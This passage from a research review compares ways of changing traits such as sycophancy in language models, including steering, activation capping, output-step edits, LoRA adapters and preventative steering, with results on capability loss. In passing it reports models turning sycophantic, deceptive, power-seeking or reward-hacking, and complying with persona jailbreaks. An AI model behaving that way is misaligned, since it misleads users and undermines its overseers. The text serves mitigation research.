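The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other methods because the researchers chose the strength that changed behaviour most, whereas an engineer who also needed to preserve capability would have chosen a lower one. But when the researchers varied the strength, SKOP still preserved much more capability than plain query steering. In the attention heads most at risk, the part of the vector that SKOP removes caused most of the loss of capability, while the part it keeps produced most of the change in behaviour. This is good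 evidence that the two effects are partly separable, even within the same heads.

Longer prompts show damage that short benchmarks can miss. Luo and colleagues steered the Llama model to put its replies in quotation marks, then asked it to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. Plain query steering hardly affected retrieval at 1,000 tokens, but accuracy fell from 99.5% there to 72.6% at 16,000 tokens. At that longer length, accuracy was 97.8% without steering and 88.2% with SKOP. Longer texts contain more tail tokens to draw attention away from the fact, so an edit that passes a short-prompt test could still harm capability in a long conversation.

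SKOP only works on query steering. A shift in the residual stream also affects keys, values and feed-forward blocks, so it could do harm in several other ways.

### Steering only the first tokens

Most steering intervenes at every new token, but an instruction that appears only once in a prompt can still affect the whole reply. *Prefix steering* intervenes only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few positions. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) first ask whether shifting one token's activation could have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt.

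For a single attention head, it can. Suppose the last prompt token has attention weight a_t (before the weights are scaled to sum to 1) and value v_t, the information that the head collects from it. An added word would have weight a_p and value v_p. The head's output is the same in both cases if steering gives the existing token

weight = a_t + a_p

value = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

If the two weights are 3 and 1, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is three-quarters v_t and one-quarter v_p. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable shift exists under fairly mild conditions if everything else in the context stays fixed. They don't prove that steering can match a prompt across all the heads and layers of a model. In their main experiments, they used ordinary difference-of-means vectors.

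The experiments covered four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in either of two formats. Steering only one or five positions often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout, and preserved more capability. Steering one position generally preserved the most capability, while steering five gave stronger control. Fading the steering out gradually was not consistently better than stopping it abruptly.

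The results on the formatting tasks are the most surprising because the steering stops long before the model writes its final answer. The effect may persist in the altered activations, which later tokens can attend to, or in the words the model has already written. In one example, steering a single token led the model to begin with an apology, and it went on to refuse without further steering. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

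Zhu and Zhu set a loose limit on capability loss. When choosing the layer and strength, they accepted settings that kept at least 80% of the unsteered score on 50 tuning examples. They also tested only whether steering could produce a behaviour, not whether it could remove one the model already had. A brief intervention may work better for traits that show in the opening words of a reply than for sycophancy, which can appear late in a long answer, when the model reaches the point on which the user is wrong.

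### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

*Activation capping* leaves an activation alone unless it falls below a threshold. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) apply it to a direction that measures how close a chat model is to its usual helpful character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are considerably larger than most models in this field. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answered 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character. The axis is

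Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation in other roles

In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end of the axis, while traits such as "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other end. Models tended to drift away from the Assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness.

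If v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is the threshold, capping replaces h by

h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 doesn't change. Steering with a strength of 2 would also raise the 3 to 5, but it would needlessly raise the 7 to 9.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%. They measured no loss of capability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The arithmetic test used 1,000 GSM8K questions, so it is much more informative than the 64- or 100-question tests in other steering experiments. However, they used the same benchmarks to choose the layers and threshold, which makes the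 chosen setting look somewhat better than it is.

The threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which they say is close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses. If so, capping probably intervenes in a good deal of normal conversation too, and inactivity can't be the only reason it does little harm to capability. Another reason may be that the shifts are small when the model is behaving normally.

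Capping also helped in some conversations involving sycophancy. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. The unmodified Qwen model encouraged the user, while the capped model was more measured and didn't reinforce the delusion. But capping can only stop a model from departing from its default character. If the default Assistant already defers to users on questions of fact, its activations may be well above the threshold when it does, in which case capping wouldn't change them.

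The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Axis* takes its threshold from one set of conversations, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. Capping would alter ordinary replies in any language where the model's normal state lies below the English threshold.

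### Detecting when to steer

Other methods use a detector to control when to steer. CAST compares the current activation with a direction that represents the condition for steering, and steers only if the two are similar enough. A related method, DSAS, uses a probe to scale the steering according to how strongly the unwanted behaviour is present.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a second filter for each coordinate of the residual stream. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate reliably distinguishes wanted from unwanted text and its current value is more typical of unwanted text. For example, if a reliable coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with the same spread in both, the method steers it only when its value is above 1.

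They tested this on toxic text. To limit the loss of capability, they allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU to fall by at most 3%. For each method, they report the strength that reduced toxicity most within these limits.

| Model | No steering | DSAS | DSAS with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 6.52% toxic | 3.52% | 0.48% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 6.42% toxic | 4.06% | 2.32% |

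Checking a coordinate's current value helped more than selecting informative coordinates in seven of eight comparisons. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that knowing when a coordinate expresses the unwanted concept matters more than knowing which coordinates can express it. Toxicity is relatively easy to detect because it is visible in the text. A sycophantic answer may look exactly like a correct one, so detecting it would require recognising that the user is wrong.

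### Editing only the output step

The methods above all change activations that later layers use. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes after the last layer, just before the output matrix. This comes close to testing whether an engineer can edit the readout alone. The shared computation has already finished for that token, and the stored weights of the output matrix stay the same.

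HeadEdit compares the final states of the model on desirable and undesirable completions of the same prompts. It subtracts the average difference, which ordinary steering would use as its vector, and keeps the few directions V along which the differences vary most from prompt to prompt. It then changes the final state h to

h' = h − αVVᵀh

With α = 1 this removes the directions, and a larger α reverses them. The token scores change as they would if the output matrix were slightly different for one step. The method makes this change only for the first token of the reply, and the size of the change depends on how much of V the current state contains.

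On questions where a user challenged a correct answer or suggested a false one, HeadEdit made three small models less sycophantic and more accurate:

| Model | Resisted the user, before | Resisted the user, after | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 37.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.9% | 31.5% | 25.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.2% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

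The test set was built from 200 questions, so the increase in resistance for Llama amounts to about seven answers at most. The user was wrong in every test, so stubbornness could explain some of the resistance. But stubbornness wouldn't lead a model to the right answer if the model had no access to it, and the share of correct answers rose in all three models.

HeadEdit also passed a control on Qwen3-4B. A probe could predict the model's behaviour from random sets of directions, yet editing those directions had almost no effect, even when it changed token scores as much as HeadEdit did. For tool use, another of the tested behaviours, a probe on the final state could predict very well whether the model needed a tool, although the model often chose wrongly. In such cases the information is available but the output step doesn't use it properly, which broadly fits the readout picture.

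The results for general capability are mixed. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the sycophancy edit, accuracy fell by 5.2% on MATH-500 but rose by 3.8% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond has only about 200 questions, so the gain could easily be chance. The loss on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is harder to attribute to chance. In four of the other combinations of edit and benchmark, scores changed by no more than 1.1%.

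Changing only the first token can harm a model's performance in maths, because that token influences how the model begins its solution and everything after it builds on that beginning. HeadEdit also has no detector for sycophancy, so it can act on a maths problem that has nothing to do with the trait.

### Breaking the argument or lowering the price

The argument's assumptions still hold for COAST and prefix steering, because both alter the general-purpose state on every prompt. But they choose a less disruptive shift or apply it less often. If they work as well on sycophancy, they would reduce the harm to general capability, and what remains could be too small to matter in practice.

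With gates and caps, the argument could fail for any task in which sycophancy never arises, because a perfect detector would keep the edit off. That would not help a pupil who presents a wrong solution and asks whether it is right, because the detector should turn the edit on in that conversation, when the model also needs to do accurate mathematics.

SKOP is stronger evidence because it can spare capability while the edit is active. The same attention heads serve the behaviour and the unrelated tasks, but removing part of the steering vector prevented most of the capability loss and kept most of the effect on behaviour. So editing a shared component doesn't have to cause serious harm. However, the null-space version failed and some loss on GSM8K remained, so the separation between behaviour and capability has limits.

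HeadEdit comes closest to contradicting the claim that a readout can't be edited separately. It reduced sycophancy without altering any earlier layer, and the model answered more questions correctly under pressure from the user. But the model did worse on MATH-500, so even this late edit was not specific to sycophancy. A gate that switched the edit off when the prompt contained no claim from the user might prevent that decline. For the pupil's wrong solution, engineers would need to test the edited model on maths problems where the user proposes an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

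## Do prompting or training change a trait at lower cost?

Steering and ablation change one part of a network without adjusting the rest, so later layers receive activations unlike those they received during training. Prompting avoids this problem because the model processes an instruction such as "be blunt with me" like any other text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it adjusts many of them together and corrects changes that make the model worse on the training data. Either method might therefore change a trait with less damage than steering or ablation.

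### Prompting, LoRA and steering on the same model

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting, training and steering on the Big Five personality traits. They prompted the model by showing it example answers for each trait and then telling it to adopt one of the traits. They trained a separate LoRA for each trait, and steered by adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer. A classifier scored how successfully each method produced the trait, from 0 to 1.

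The steering results come only from Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 2 billion parameters. For that model, the table gives the gain in trait score and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Trait | Prompting, trait | Prompting, MMLU | LoRA, trait | LoRA, MMLU | Steering, trait | Steering, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.24 | −7 | +0.21 | −9 | +0.10 | −3 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 | −7 | +0.78 | +1 | +0.29 | −43 |
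| Extraversion | +0.91 | −6 | +0.78 | 0 | +0.64 | −14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 | −7 | +0.97 | −13 | +0.44 | −45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 | −8 | +0.95 | −15 | +0.50 | −25 |
| Average | +0.69 | −7 | +0.74 | −7 | +0.39 | −26 |

Of the methods tested, steering changed every trait the least and harmed general capability by far the most. Prompting and LoRA lowered MMLU scores by the same amount on average, although Handa and colleagues describe prompting as less harmful to capability. Openness hardly changed under any method, probably because the model was already open.

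The steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer, because losses of 43 and 45 points are too large to come from lost knowledge alone. A model would have to start at about 70% to lose that much and still score as well as guessing, and 70% would be a high score for a model this small. Handa and colleagues chose the steering strength that best produced the trait, so a weaker vector would have done less harm, but it would also have been further behind the other methods at producing the trait.

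The smaller differences are less certain. The MMLU sample had 350 questions, and each condition ran once. If a method changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the change in score is about 5 points. GAIA, which tests general assistant tasks, had only 53 questions. On average, prompting raised the GAIA score by 8 points, while LoRA lowered it by 6 and steering by 7, but 8 points is about four questions.

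The third test, BBQ, measures social bias on questions that don't contain enough information to answer. Prompting shifted Gemma's bias score by at most 7.3, LoRA by up to 22.3 and steering by up to 29.7. A large shift in either direction is unwelcome, because a positive shift means more stereotyped answers and a negative one means more answers that go against the stereotype. Steering agreeableness and steering neuroticism both gave −29.7, so the steered model was probably giving much the same answers in both cases.

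Neither prompting nor LoRA lowered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score by more than 4 points for any trait. The agreeableness LoRA raised the trait score by 0.95 and lowered MMLU by 3 points. However, Handa and colleagues did not use GSM8K, the test on which NPTI's neuron edits had reduced the same model's performance most.

These experiments add a personality on request, which prompts do well. Prompts can be less effective against a trait the model learned in training. In the bad medical model, for example, copying 17 attention heads worked better than either safe example answers or an instruction to be safe.

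### Steering towards a trait during training

In their work on persona vectors, Anthropic researchers compared steering after fine-tuning with steering during it, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and extracted a persona vector for each trait from contrasting responses. Adding this vector to the activations produced the trait, and the vector's strength in the activations before a response predicted how strongly the response would show the trait.

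The researchers fine-tuned models on flawed data to give them unwanted traits. Models trained on wrong answers to maths questions, for example, became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Subtracting the persona vector while the trained model ran reversed these changes but could lower MMLU accuracy.

The alternative, *preventative steering*, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Suppose the replies in the training data have an average component of 2 along the trait direction, and the model's own replies have a component of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the weights towards producing a component of 2. If the researcher adds 2 throughout training, the activations already match the data, so the weights don't need to change in that direction. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the component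 returns to 0. In this simplified picture,

change stored in the weights = t − α

where t is the change that the data call for and α is the amount added during training. Preventative steering kept the traits low with little or no loss on MMLU. The finished model runs without any added vector, so its later layers don't have to cope with a constant shift.

Persona vectors can also identify harmful training data before anyone uses it. The researchers scored each dataset by

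projection difference = (average activation on the dataset's replies − average activation on the model's own replies) · v

where v is the persona vector. This score predicted how much of the trait a model would acquire. In a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the highest scores for sycophancy produced the most sycophancy. This still held after a language model had filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic roleplay, for instance, tended to activate the sycophancy vector. Leaving out such data would prevent some of the trait without any change to the model's activations.

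### Learning new facts without inventing others

Teaching a model new facts is a harder test of these two methods. A true fact the model has never seen closely resembles a made-up one, so learning to state such facts may make the model more likely to state falsehoods. If hallucination and the recall of new facts depend on the same mechanism, suppressing hallucination should also impair that recall.

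In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each presented in 20 differently worded conversations. They then asked about each fact in new words. To measure hallucination, they had a language model score 200 answers to other questions from 0 to 100. The score was about 20 before training, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it. For each kind of steering, they found the strength that returned the score to its original level.

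| Condition | New facts answered correctly | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering | 79% | Largely preserved |

Both methods reached the same hallucination score, which makes this comparison fairer than most. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points, while preventative steering lowered it by 14. The larger drop is what we would expect from the readout argument, since the direction for inventing facts evidently also matters for recalling recently learned ones. But the smaller drop shows that most of the 56-point loss came from the subtraction method, and that a model can have the new knowledge and still hallucinate at a normal level.

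The researchers also tried preventative steering while training the model on correct medical advice and, separately, on text it had written itself, neither of which had an unwanted trait to prevent. Steering towards sycophancy or hallucination during this training reduced the model's scores for those traits from their original levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The simplified formula predicts this, because if t is zero, training has to store a change of −α to cancel the added vector.

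Unlike the earlier tests, this one reduced traits that the released model already had, so it is especially relevant to sycophancy. Even with a score near zero, the model could be damaged in ways MMLU can't detect, such as agreeing less with users who are right or being less willing to answer at all.

In one preliminary run, the researchers added a strong evil vector while training on correct medical advice. The original model scored 72.4% on MMLU, the model trained with steering scored 72.3%, and the model trained without it scored 68.8%. Both trained models made medical mistakes 4% of the time, down from 12%, so the steering didn't prevent the model from learning the useful part of the data.

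### Adapters that researchers can scale and invert

Fine-tuning can also produce a trait edit that engineers can adjust afterwards. In 2026, a group of researchers trained ten LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. They repeated the work, with fewer tests, on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They adapted a recipe called Open Character Training:

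1. Write a short *constitution*, a first-person description of the intended character.
2. Have a second model, the teacher, write one reply that fits the description and one that doesn't.
3. Train the model to give the first reply a higher probability relative to the second, a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
4. Have the model write reflections on its own character and conversations with itself, then train it further on that text.

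Each LoRA is a set of changes ΔW to the model's weight matrices, so engineers can combine two of them by ordinary addition:

W_new = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

The numbers s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each trait, and a negative number inverts the trait. Combining an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion changed each trait about as much as its adapter did alone. On impossible puzzles, Gemma 3 27B's responses became increasingly frustrated, to the point of pleading for help in capital letters. An adapter that lowers neuroticism reduced this frustration, and so did inverting the adapter that raises neuroticism.

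For small changes, it is unsurprising that reversing the sign of s reverses the effect, because adding sΔW to the weights changes the trait score by about s(g·ΔW), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Larger changes make this approximation less accurate and do more damage. Single adapters had little or no effect on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but the researchers describe all three as multiple-choice tests, so the GSM8K results may miss errors that would appear in worked solutions. With five adapters active in Llama at random strengths, MMLU scores mostly stayed stable until the strengths added up to about 2, after which losses became much more likely. Larger models tolerated higher total strengths.

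The adapters also affected behaviour outside their target traits. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Raising it reduced successful jailbreaks but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Raising both agreeableness and conscientiousness together reduced jailbreaks with few extra refusals.

As a control, the researchers used the same recipe to train an adapter on a constitution that told the model not to change on any of the five traits. When users wrongly challenged a correct answer, this adapter changed the model's rate of apology almost as much as the adapter for raising agreeableness did. Without the control, that change would have looked like an effect of agreeableness, so fine-tuning experiments need matched controls as much as steering experiments do.

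The effects of adapters may also last longer than those of prompts. In 15-turn conversations, an instruction to be less open worked at first, but the model drifted back towards its usual level of openness. With an adapter or activation capping, openness stayed low. The researchers did not match the three methods' initial strength, so the instruction may have been the weakest.

### When training for a trait lowers accuracy

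Developers often make their models warmer on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the side effects in five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing the meaning or the facts, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

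The warm models made more mistakes on all four question-answering tests:

| Test | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| MedQA, medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo, conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 4.9 points |

In a regression across models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Warmth training therefore made the models more sycophantic, although nobody had trained them to agree with false claims.

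Deference can't explain all the errors. In the basic tests, the user offers no opinion, so on a trivia question there is nothing for the model to agree with. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but when Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

To find out whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The result is also encouraging for removing sycophancy, because making the models colder mostly didn't harm accuracy and sometimes improved it. However, they acknowledge that the two sets of replies may have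 differed in more than warmth.

Standard benchmarks would not have revealed most of the problem. On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models performed about as well as the originals, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models apparently kept their knowledge and arithmetic but used them less reliably in open-ended conversation. This differs from the damage the readout argument predicts. Warmth itself seems to include habits that conflict with accuracy, much as people soften hard truths to be kind.

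Prompting for warmth had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. When the user stated a wrong belief, a system prompt asking for warmth lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B. Even a method that doesn't change the weights can therefore substantially reduce accuracy if the requested trait brings another with it.

The side effects of training a trait may depend on the examples used. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and ask whether this comes from empathy itself or from how developers build the data. They rewrite the conversations so that the user is disagreeable while the assistant stays warm and calms things down. Such examples of warm disagreement could help a model learn warmth and agreeableness separately,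 because in most ordinary data a warm reply is also an agreeable one.

### Ten failures and a capability check

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, is the widest test of training as a remedy. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented and tested training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on one problem at a time in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

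For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely.

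For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the problem in conversations with an AI auditor. But the improvement was often partial. In two sycophancy runs with the complete set-up, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

Nearly all the sycophancy methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. A model can produce such answers if it sees the question without the user's opinion, and training can then teach it to give the same answer when the opinion is included. This uses an ability the model already has and keeps the training text close to what it would normally write, which may help limit damage to its general capability.

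Chen and colleagues checked whether each method harmed capability, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The best methods maintained or raised the MMLU score for eight of the ten problems, and the GSM8K score for seven. The largest GSM8K loss was 10 points, for the method against reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

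IFEval scores fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception and hallucination. All these losses passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

All ten IFEval scores fell, which is stronger evidence of damage than any single fall. If the changes were independent and equally likely to be rises or falls, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. They aren't independent, since they share the same prompts and some of the same models, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would have been a more sensitive check. If the model's success changed on a fifth of the 200 prompts, this comparison would have a margin of error of about 6 points,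 small enough to detect the five largest losses.

The agents also had no reason to protect capability beyond what the check required. A method that lost 10 points on IFEval but scored slightly better on safety ranked above one that lost nothing. A 3-point limit on capability loss, like one Raj used for steering, would have ruled out many of these methods and might have led the agents to ones that reduced capability less.

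In an early experiment on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples to address all ten problems at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that significantly worsened any of the ten problems, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware that it was being tested. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Training can therefore change several traits together in a frontier model, though this experiment provides less evidence about whether it harms abilities such as mathematics.

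### A new part that reads old information

According to the argument, if a trait has no part that can be edited separately, it can be removed only by changing parts of the model that also serve other functions. But training can instead add a part that counteracts the trait.

The smallest LoRA shows how. With rank one, the product BA is a single column b times a single row aᵀ, and the output of the adapted matrix for an input x is

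Wx + (a·x)b

A rank-one adapter adds the column b to the output, scaled by a·x, the product of the row a and the input x. If a·x is zero, the output is unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the input, so it has no equivalent of a. The Big Five adapters still changed the traits strongly when reduced to rank one, and capability held up.

Suppose that the model's state contains two numbers, one for the user's claim and one for a conflict between that claim and the truth. The claim pushes the model towards agreement with a strength of 2. Training adds a reader that responds to the conflict with a push of −3:

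| Situation | State | Push before training | Push after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| User is right | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| User makes no claim | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The model now disagrees only with users who are wrong, and the information about the claim is still available for other tasks. An engineer searching the original network for a component to switch off could not have found this solution, because it relies on a component that didn't exist yet. The readout picture makes the solution more plausible, because if the model already represents the user's belief and the truth for general purposes, a new component can use both without altering either.

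None of these experiments shows that training produced such a reader, because they measured behaviour and not mechanism. Training could instead have weakened the shared representations slightly in many places, which would fit the widespread losses on IFEval. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record when a trained adapter is active. A separate reader for sycophancy should have little effect on a maths problem that includes no opinion from the user, and a large effect when the user proposes a wrong solution.

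Training also teaches a model only the distinctions needed to fit its data. If the user is wrong in every example, responding to any claim fits the data as well as responding only to false claims, so the model may learn to contradict everyone. The warm models had the reverse problem, because little in their training data separated kindness from agreement.

A reader that counteracts sycophancy would leave the original tendency in place, so later training for another purpose could bring the sycophancy back, as with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues studied.
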